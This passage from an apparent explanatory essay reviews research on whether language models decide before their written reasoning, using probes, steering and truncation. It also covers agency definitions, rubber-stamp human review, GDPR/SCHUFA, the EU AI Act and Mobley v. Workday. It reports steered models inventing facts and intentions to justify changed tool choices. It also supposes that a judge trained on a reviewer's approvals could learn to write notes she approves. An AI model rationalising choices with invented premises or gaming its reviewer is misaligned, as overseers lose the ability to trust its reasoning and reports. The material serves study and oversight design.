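
Here α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning began. They then tried to suppress tool calls in cases where the model normally made one, and to induce them where it did not, with 100 new cases for each test. At the strongest settings, these shares of the choices flipped:

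| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%. Steering with an unrelated true-or-false direction of similar size flipped no answers, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the model.

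Cox and colleagues compared their probe directions with random directions of equal size. The probe directions always flipped more answers, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. The random directions also flipped answers, but the share levelled off at around half, as it would if a model could no longer reason and was guessing on yes-or-no questions.

Steering therefore shows that these directions can influence the answer, but for several reasons it doesn't show that the model had decided on its answer before the reasoning.

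Both teams took the steering direction from a point before the reasoning began but applied it to every token the model wrote afterwards. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering the tokens that state the answer may have biased the answer directly, and they suggest stopping before the final phrase. A mediation test, like the one for the fraud score, would also help. If an unsteered copy of the model receives the steered model's reasoning and gives the flipped answer, the influence can pass through the text.

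**Strength.** The direction is the difference between the average tool case and the average no-tool case, so adding it once would move a typical no-tool case to where tool cases normally lie in that layer. The flip rates in the table come from adding it 12 times, or 30 times for GLM on BFCL. When Esakkiraja and colleagues added it 4 times, only 3% to 16% of choices flipped. The direction that the probe reads is therefore probably one of several influences on the model's choice.

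**The reasoning seems to contribute to the decision.** The strongest steering flipped 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning switched off and 26% to 62% with it switched on, and the rate was higher with reasoning in every matching test. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, switching it on should not have made the decision easier to change. The longer text may have given the steering more chances to act, or the altered reasoning may itself have changed the model's choice.

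In all eight tests, the unsteered model had also written more reasoning, on average, for the cases that later flipped than for those that resisted. In the test that induced tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, for instance, the averages were 420 tokens for the cases that flipped and 158 for those that resisted. The model may have had only a weak leaning in the cases that flipped.

### Reasoning that supports a changed answer

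The steered models usually justified their new choices. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool controls the volume. The unsteered model writes that it cannot play songs. The steered model notes the same limitation, then writes that the user must want the volume changed and sets it to 100.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had induced a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had mainly invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in the other five it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Its reasoning resembles a language model's explanation of a verdict that a fixed rule has imposed, except that the pressure comes from inside the model.

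Cox and colleagues also found invented premises, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, the premises were correct but the answer contradicted them. One model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible. The researchers argue that such answers bypass the written reasoning, since nothing in the text supports them.

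That argument applies to a minority of cases. A language model classified a random sample of 200 steered answers. It labeled 40 as having correct premises and an unsupported conclusion, 47 as having false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, and 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Many flips may therefore reflect damage to the steered model's reasoning as much as a targeted change of answer. The classifications were also imperfect, as a second run gave the same label only 81.5% of the time.

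All of these justifications come from models that researchers had pushed towards an answer. They show that a model can write a plausible argument for a choice that something else caused, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used another method in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They let a model write its full reasoning, then cut it off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. This produces a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning. If the sequence for a refund claim is "pay, pay, refuse, refuse, refuse", the answer last changed after the second sentence of reasoning.

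They tested four models from the Qwen3 family, plus GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. How often the answer stayed the same throughout depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 8–31% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions overall, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% depends on the mix of tasks. Not counting brief flips, the answer changed on about 1% of tool choices and 77% of the mathematics problems.

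To save computing time, the researchers trained a probe to recognise when the current answer was likely to be the final one, and stopped the model at that point. With Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question on multiple choice and mathematics, and lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. Stopping the model before any reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics.

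An answer that never changes can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the model's answer stayed the same on 39.2% of questions, but its overall accuracy was only 5.2%. It therefore gave an unchanging wrong answer on at least 34% of them.

The paper's title claims more than this method can show. The last change of answer can be identified only after seeing the whole sequence. The reasoning after that change could still have altered the answer, just as the refund desk's gate could cancel a refusal that it lets stand. If the judge rechecks the date of purchase and finds it was right, the check doesn't change the verdict, but a different date would have.

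Forcing a model to answer immediately can also produce an answer when it was not yet leaning toward any option. Some of these forced guesses will match the final answer by chance, about a quarter of them if the guesses are random and there are four options.

### Where the reasoning does the work

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used a similar method on school arithmetic and got nearly the opposite result. Two Qwen 2.5 models each wrote solutions to 200 word problems from the benchmark GSM8K. After each step, Garcia cut the solution short and asked for the answer. These are the shares of correct answers:

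| Steps completed | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% |
| Full solution | 56% | 49% |

After the first written step, the 3B model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and the 7B model could answer only 4.1%. That is about four problems for each model, and the confidence intervals extend to roughly 9% and 10%. Even at those upper limits, the models needed more than one written step for the great majority of their correct answers.

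The larger model did worse on full solutions, so the test's format may have lowered the scores. But a second test showed the same pattern. When Garcia supplied more and more of a correct solution to each of 100 problems, accuracy rose from 5% after one step to 27%, 53% and 77% after the next three, and reached 99% with the whole solution.

The measure counts only correct answers, so it would not reflect any early idea a model may have had of the answer's rough size, or a wrong answer that it later corrected. The figures do show that the models did not start with the right number and then write a derivation for it.

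Written reasoning can also strongly affect the actions of models that drive vehicles. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that take in camera images, write reasoning and then choose an action. When they replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version but left the images unchanged, the models' F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

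They then trained models to choose the action before writing the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the action. In both driving and robotic manipulation, the capable models performed better this way than when they reasoned first or gave no reasoning. Lin and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in their training as well as their order, so the improvement doesn't establish where the decision forms. Still, both findings are consistent with the idea that a model may be able to choose well from the images alone, yet follow bad reasoning when that reasoning comes first.

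Garcia identified a weakness in tests that insert errors into a model's written reasoning. Many worked solutions end with a line stating the answer, and the model may just copy it. For Qwen 2.5 3B, corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when that line was present, but by only 4 when Garcia had removed it. A researcher who saw only the first figure might conclude that the last steps contained the important calculation.

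Cox and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring that the wrong reasoning not state the answer it implied. In the driving test, if the false reasoning named a manoeuvre, the model may have copied it without following the argument. The text would still have caused the action, but the result would be weaker evidence about whether the model normally chooses its actions by reasoning.

### What could reconcile the results

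The task probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of model. Both Cox and colleagues' study and Garcia's tested Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. On anachronisms and social behaviour, probes predicted these models' answers almost perfectly before any reasoning. On school arithmetic, the same two models almost never had the right answer after one step. Datta and colleagues found a similar contrast within Qwen3-4B, which kept the same answer throughout on 98% of tool choices but on only 19% of mathematics problems.

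Choosing a tool or spotting an iPhone in 1945 mostly requires recognising something, which a model can do in one pass through its layers. Arithmetic problems need intermediate results, and writing them down lets the model use them in later passes. The answer stayed the same on 39% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the model scored 5.2%, and on 27% of competition mathematics questions from AIME 2026, where it scored 72.7%, so difficulty alone does not explain whether the answer changes.

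An early guess is also more likely to match the final answer by chance when there are fewer possible answers. A guess on a yes-or-no question has about an even chance of matching, but a guess at an unknown number will almost never match. This difference accounts for part of the gap between choosing a tool and solving a sum.

The studies also measured different things. A probe can detect a slight leaning across many cases. A forced answer shows the model's best guess at one moment, and Garcia counted that guess only if it was correct. If a model leaned weakly towards the right answer on every question, a probe could score very well even though the model's forced answer changed several times.

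Training for long reasoning may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that reasoning models may work out more of the answer in the text. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool choices before its written reasoning began, which again suggests that the task matters. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not try to steer the model, because it routes each token through only some of its parts and needs a different steering technique. Cox and colleagues may therefore have failed to steer it because their method did not suit it.

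Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku in the verse experiment, these are small open models, and much larger ones may behave differently. A larger model can do more in a single run, so it may settle more questions before writing anything, though it may also be given harder ones. In the refund desk's judge, a plain thirty-day refusal probably forms before the written reasoning, while a disputed calculation of a partial refund probably forms during it. The engineers would have to test each kind of claim separately.

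### Finding information and changing behaviour

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where a model holds a piece of information is also the best place to change it. Earlier researchers had used a form of activation patching to find the layers where a language model holds a fact, then edited the weights in those layers so that it would give a different answer.

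Hase and colleagues found that knowing a fact's location was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact successfully by editing layers where patching had not found it. This can happen because information travels through many stages of a model, and a change at any of them may alter the result. Similarly, at the refund desk, the scorer produces the fraud score, but the head of payments can reverse a refusal by raising the override's threshold without changing the scorer.

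Researchers can now use steering to change a model's behaviour without editing its weights, but the mismatch remains. GLM-Z1-9B's tool choices were highly predictable on both benchmarks, but at the strongest settings steering suppressed 58% of its tool calls on BFCL and only 11% on When2Call. On When2Call, the rate was already 10% at strength 4 and was barely higher at strength 12. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for anachronisms had an AUC above 0.9, yet steering along its direction changed almost no answers.

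An intervention can also work without revealing how the model normally reaches its answer. In a related result from Van Dort and Heuss's citation experiments, corrupting one attention head had a much larger effect than restoring one. An engineer who wants the judge to stop refusing valid claims therefore has to try the change and count the refusals. A probe can suggest where to begin, but its accuracy doesn't predict whether the change will work.

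## Agency, control and responsibility: components, operators and human reviewers

The head of payments could have saved the kettle refund by raising the override's threshold, but never saw the claim. The override refused it, but a fixed rule has no goal for the refusal to serve. People might call either of them "the decider", because the word covers three roles:

- **Cause:** something whose actual output made the difference to the outcome.
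- **Agent:** something that acts for a goal.
- **Controller:** a party that can change the rule. (Data protection law uses this word more narrowly, for whoever determines why and how to process personal data.)

A shopkeeper who refuses a refund across the counter fills all three roles. In a pipeline, different parties can fill them, and two parties can share a role. For example, if the shop rents its fraud scorer from another company, that company controls the score and the shop controls the threshold.

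### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way on some ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chances of getting it are:

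going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will go left once it has had time to learn this. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The but-for test changes a component's output in one case. The adaptation test changes what the outputs lead to, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether it behaves differently in later cases. The new behaviour must also depend on the consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice.

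Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat alone does not meet this definition, because it would work the same way if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

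The refund desk's override, which has a fixed threshold, resembles the thermostat. If a new law fined the shop heavily for every valid claim it refused, the override would still refuse claims at 0.9 until someone changed the threshold. The head of payments would probably raise it. The override therefore passes the test only together with the person who sets it.

Suppose the shop trains its chat router on customers' ratings. Customers approve of 80% of the large model's answers to legal questions and 60% of the small model's, so the router learns to send those questions to the large model. An update then raises the small model's approval to 90%. A router that is still training, and sometimes tries the small model, will switch to it, while a frozen copy will keep using the large model. The router is therefore an agent only together with its training process, which is also how Kenton and colleagues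 treat systems that learn from rewards.

The test can also identify the router's goal. If the update had made the small model's answers more accurate but no more popular, the router would have kept using the large model. It adapts to customer ratings, and to accuracy only to the extent that customers rate accurate answers more highly.

A judge that copies a score is similar to the actor-critic arrangement analysed by Kenton and colleagues. A critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor follows the critic's advice. If the world changes, the critic's predictions should change too, but the actor changes only when the advice does. Kenton and colleagues classify the two as separate agents with different goals, but as a single agent in a less detailed model.

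The judge in the Bitcoin pipeline followed the risk score in a similar way. If criminals changed their methods so that low-scoring transactions became the dangerous ones, the judge's flags would change only after someone retrained the detector. But unlike the actor, which learns to follow the critic, the judge had frozen weights, so on its own it looks more like the thermostat. A language model might still adapt to a prompt that described new consequences, such as a month-long freeze on every flagged account. The audit varied the score and the wording of the instructions, so it didn't test this.

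### Where to draw the boundary

Whether the override counts as an agent depended on whether the head of payments was part of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from a common definition with four parts and argue that each part depends on a choice by the observer:

- **A boundary between the system and its surroundings.** A person feeling their way with a stick could include the stick or not.
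- **Being the source of its own actions.** The answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the description "aims for 20°C".
- **Adaptation.** The override gives different outputs for scores of 0.4 and 0.93, so it adapts to the score. It also applies the same rule every time, so by another standard it never adapts.

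The argument is purely philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

Both papers accept that agency is relative to a frame. Kenton and colleagues add that once the frame is fixed, experiments can give a definite answer about whether something is an agent. They allow only frames in which an investigator can measure and change every variable. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

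At the refund desk, prediction is a good guide to what an analysis should include. A regulator who considers only the override would conclude that fines can't reduce refusals, because fines would never change how the rule operates. The regulator would predict the effect of fines better by also considering the head of payments. The cause of the kettle refusal is the same in either analysis.

The choice of where to draw the system's boundary matters more when someone wants to avoid blame. A shop could draw it around the software alone and say that "the algorithm" refused the claim. A software vendor could draw it around its customers and call its product a mere tool. Each description might be accurate for the boundary it uses, so responsibility has to depend on something else, and control is the obvious candidate.

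*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons. "Tracing" requires the behaviour to lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. The kettle refusal mostly satisfies tracing, because it leads back to the head of payments. It fails tracking, because a kettle arriving cracked is a good reason for a refund and the override does not respond to it.

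### How a reviewer becomes a formality

A human reviewer at the end of a pipeline should improve tracking, since a person can respond to a fact that the rule ignores. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that human review policies for government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

Suppose an employee at the shop has to sign every refusal. She sees the judge's notes but not the customer's photographs. Approving a refusal takes one click, while disagreeing with it requires a written explanation, and her manager counts how many claims she closes each hour. She can formally decide to pay the kettle claim, but she has little reason to suspect that she should.

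Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, adds to the problems of information and incentives. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias: following incorrect advice (commission) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (omission). A reviewer who sees only refusals can't correct errors of omission, because claims that the pipeline wrongly paid never reach her.

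Practice may not make human reviewers better at oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising a system erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Oversight matters most in rare cases that demand experience, and people who mainly watch a system work get little of that experience.

A component that is still learning may also adapt to its reviewer. Kenton and colleagues note that an agent whose actions a person can override will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about the override. If the shop trained its judge on the employee's approvals, the judge could learn to write notes that she approves, whether or not the refusals were sound.

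**What an override rate can show.** Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules a share f of the right ones. Then

share overruled = e·c + (1 − e)·f

errors after review = e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·f

| Wrong recommendations (e) | Caught (c) | Right ones overruled (f) | Share overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
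| 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The reviewer in the last row is as skilled as the one above, but she more than doubles the errors because there are few mistakes for her to catch and she wrongly overrules some of the many correct recommendations. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that review is a formality, since a perfect reviewer would overrule only 1% of recommendations if 1% were wrong.

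The shop could test this more directly by showing reviewers matched sets of claims with the recommendation reversed in half of them, much as the auditors changed only the judge's score. If the reviewers' decisions reverse too, the recommendation is determining the outcome and the reviewers are only approving it.

### Experiments on deference

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The candidates had comparable qualifications, and people would probably overrule the system more often if it recommended someone who was plainly worse.

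The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, as were those with more favourable attitudes to AI. The shop may have required an explanation at the refund desk to make overrides more careful, but the extra work could also discourage them.

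Telling people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to help them judge its output well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that tested ways of helping people judge the output of an AI system they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that it is not easy to give them meaningful help.

These results come from experiments with no manager or angry customer, so the rates may not carry over to a workplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. It can also change over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice. A company that measured deference only in the first month could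 be misled.

### When review changes outcomes

Reviewers rely less on a recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* attributes this finding to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who also found that people trusted and liked such designs less. At the refund desk, the employee would read the claim and record "pay" or "refuse" before the software showed her its recommendation. This would take longer, but it would leave a record of how often the recommendation changed her mind.

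*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation that quoted the thirty-day clause next to the purchase date would help the employee spot the judge's mistake, while a fluent paragraph about the customer's "risk profile" would give them nothing to check.

The reviewer also needs suitable working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires, among other things, that she know she may overrule the system, have the relevant information when she decides, and be able to slow the queue without damaging her career. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

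The shop could mix such cases into ordinary work to measure c directly. If the employee caught 6 of 20 planted mistakes, the estimate would be 30%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The shop would also need to plant correct recommendations that look doubtful, or it might reward her for overruling everything.

### Operators who take the blame

A reviewer with no power over a decision can still be formally responsible for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

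The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, show how limited an operator's control can be. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recounts how the aircraft's automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to retake control. An investigator who considered only the pilots' actions would have missed the role of the automation, which the pilots had not designed and could not overcome.

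At the refund desk, the employee's signature on the kettle refusal could have the same effect. The customer would complain about her, and the shop would retrain her and leave the threshold at 0.9.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law makes some protections depend on whether a person took part in a decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

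A refused kettle refund is probably too minor to qualify. Refused credit is a standard example of a decision that does, so that requirement was not in dispute in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA also clearly produced its scores automatically (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The open question was whether a score counts as a "decision" when a bank issues the refusal.

The CJEU held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that ruling otherwise would risk a "lacuna in legal protection". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

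The ruling rests on the German court's account of how banks use SCHUFA's scores, so another scoring company could argue that its own customers often lend to people with low scores. Lending records could show whether this is true, but a written policy that staff "consider all the circumstances" would be much weaker evidence.

After its judgment, the CJEU returned the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which, as Michalsons explains, had to decide whether an exemption in German law permits this kind of scoring. SCHUFA's score can therefore be a decision under Article 22 and still be lawful.

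### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

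These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

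Article 14 addresses several causes of rubber-stamping, but it sets no minimum for how many mistakes a reviewer should catch. A provider could include an override button and a warning about automation bias, and reviewers might still approve nearly everything. Regulators will need evidence of what reviewers do as well as what the interface allows. The Act's record-keeping duties could provide some of that evidence.

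### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is considering whether a company that sells screening software can be liable as the employer's agent. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, a party that acts on another's behalf, which does not depend on the adaptation test.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He claims Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it is a software vendor and that the employment laws he relies on don't cover it. It has also said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants,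 lawsuit against Workday claims*.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday acted as an agent of employers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. Other courts had held that a third party becomes such an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software takes part in these choices by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and doesn't just apply the employer's criteria by rote.

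That distinction could matter for other vendors. If an employer requires a nursing licence and the software removes applicants without one, the employer has set the rule. If the vendor's model instead learns what a promising applicant looks like, much of the rule comes from the vendor, even though the employer sees a similar list of rejected applicants in both cases.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would succeed only if they knew. Without agency liability, it seemed nobody would be liable. Lin also found nothing in the statutes to distinguish delegating to software from delegating to a person, because earlier courts had asked what function the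 employer had handed over, not how the third party carried it out.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had argued in support of Mobley that Workday was also an "employment agency", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Lin rejected that theory because Mobley had not shown that Workday finds workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but the claims of disparate impact remained. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anybody intended it.

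On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to pursue their age claims against Workday together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at that stage as low. Workday can ask the court to reverse the decision after the parties have exchanged evidence. Courts then look more closely at whether the applicants are in similar positions, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

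In June 2026 the dispute was partly about where, geographically, the decisions were made. Workday argued that California's employment law should not cover people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The applicants replied that the scores and rejections originate in California, because Workday designs, trains and runs its tools at its headquarters there. The court let those claims continue, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

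The applicants then asked for class status, which would let them sue on behalf of many others, Hoff (2026) reported on 15 September in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, summarises their evidence in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. That evidence includes many rejections that arrived at night or on weekends, and a gap in rejection rates for Black applicants of more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce.

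A figure like that shows that chance is a very poor explanation, but not that the gap is large. If two groups of 500,000 applicants each had rejection rates of around 80%, one standard deviation of the difference between them would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/500,000 + 1/500,000)) = 0.0008

or 0.08 percentage points. Eighteen of these make a gap of about 1.4 points. With fewer applicants, the same figure would mean a larger gap. The figure also doesn't identify the component that produced the difference, which could come from Workday's models, the employers' requirements or the recruiters. To separate these, an expert could rerun past applications with Workday's scores removed or replaced and see which candidates would have advanced. Even that would require an assumption about what recruiters would have done with a different list.

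Workday opposed class treatment on 10 November 2026, arguing that the applicants can't show that its tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). The argument has some force, because the same software could decide the outcome at an employer that rejects everyone below a certain score and have no effect at one that ignores the score. The applicants answer that a common design produced the disparity across employers. So far the court has ruled on what the applicants may try to prove, but it has not found that Workday's tools discriminated or that the company in fact acted as an agent.

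### Can the last actor escape?

Tracing decisions upstream risks letting everyone involved blame someone else. A bank officer could blame the credit score, an employer could blame Workday, and Workday could blame its customers' settings. The person who signs the refusal would then have less reason to read the file.

Holding the vendor responsible doesn't have to make the employer less responsible, so the objection isn't decisive. Under the causal measures, several components can each have full responsibility for one outcome. The 2024 order in the Workday case states that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, so agency liability adds the vendor without releasing the employer. Likewise, the SCHUFA judgment makes the scoring agency answerable for its score without excusing the bank from its own duties.

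Making more parties liable can still weaken incentives in practice. If a vendor and an employer expect to share the damages, each may spend less on testing than it would have alone. In her order, Lin explained when a second liable party is worth having. An earlier court had refused to make individual supervisors personally liable, partly because their employer was already liable and could correct them. Lin reasoned that employers did not appear to have such tight control over Workday's tools, so holding Workday liable would not merely duplicate the employers' liability.

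The same reasoning applies to the employee at the refund desk. If she had the photograph of the cracked kettle, the authority to pay and enough time to read the claim, she shares responsibility for the refusal she signed, whatever the threshold was. If she had only the judge's notes and thirty seconds, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who designed her job.

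## Making decision points visible

The refund desk employee may share responsibility for the refused kettle refund, depending partly on what the software showed her. Nobody can establish that later unless the shop kept a record. An investigator trying to find which component made the decision needs to know what each component received, what it returned, and what else it could have done.

### What a complete record contains

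The record for each component should include its input, output and version, any threshold or setting it applied, and the alternative it did not take. For the kettle claim, with invented version numbers, it might look like this:

| Step | Component | Input | Setting | Output | Alternative not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scorer, version 4.2 | Account age, delivery address, past claims | None | 0.93 | A score below 0.9 |
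| 2 | Judge, model 7, prompt 12 | Claim, score, returns policy | Context of 32,000 tokens, random seed 518 | Refuse, citing clause 12 | Pay |
| 3 | Gate, version 3 | Refusal, clause 12, dates of delivery and claim | None | Cancel the refusal | Let it stand |
| 4 | Override, version 9 | Score of 0.93 | Refuse at 0.9 or more, set by the head of payments | Fired: refuse | Leave the verdict at "pay" |
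| 5 | Letter writer, model 2 | Final verdict, judge's notes | Random seed 519 | Letter about the thirty-day limit | Letter without a reason |

An investigator can use this record to identify the override as the deciding component. The record also shows that the letter was misleading because the letter writer received the judge's notes but nothing about the override.

If even one field is missing, some questions have no answer:

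| Missing field | What the shop can no longer settle |
|---|---|
| Gate's output | Whether the judge's refusal would have been enough without the override |
| Override's threshold | Whether the rule in force that day covered a score of 0.93 |
| Judge's input | Whether the judge misread the date or never received it |
| Judge's version | Whether a re-run would use the judge that made the mistake or a later one |
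| Letter writer's input | Whether the thirty-day reason came from the judge's notes or the letter writer invented it |

The shop also needs a log entry when a gate or rule runs but does nothing. Suppose the override normally fires on 2% of claims and the software logs it only when it fires. On a day with 100 claims, there is a 13% chance that it never fires, so an empty log could mean either that no claim triggered the override or that the override is broken. An entry such as "ran, score 0.41, did not fire" shows that it ran.

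Logs should distinguish a component that failed from one that ran and found nothing. When Chaughule and colleagues first ran their money-laundering detection pipeline on simulated bank transfers, a network proxy intercepted the calls to the language model's server, so the pipeline received no verdicts. Logs should also record settings, because an unset context length had already disabled the language model judge in their first Bitcoin runs.

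### Why a re-run is worth more than a longer log

To establish what caused a decision, an investigator needs to know what would have happened otherwise, and a log records only what happened. For a fixed rule, the investigator can work this out on paper, such as that the override would not have fired at 0.4. But the log can't show whether the judge would still have refused given a score of 0.2, so the shop has to run the judge again with that one value replaced.

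During the Bitcoin audit, Chaughule and colleagues found that one of the investigator's tools had returned information derived from the dataset's true labels in 17 of 154 investigations. The logs showed that the answers had leaked but not whether the leak had affected any outcome. A more detailed log would have contained more of the leaked text without answering that question, so the researchers reran those cases without the leaked fields. Every lawful case had the same outcome. One illicit case changed, but the change came through the override, which never reads those fields.

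To make this possible, the shop has to keep each component's exact input and version and be able to substitute a different output. It also has to disconnect the re-run from the systems that pay customers and send letters.

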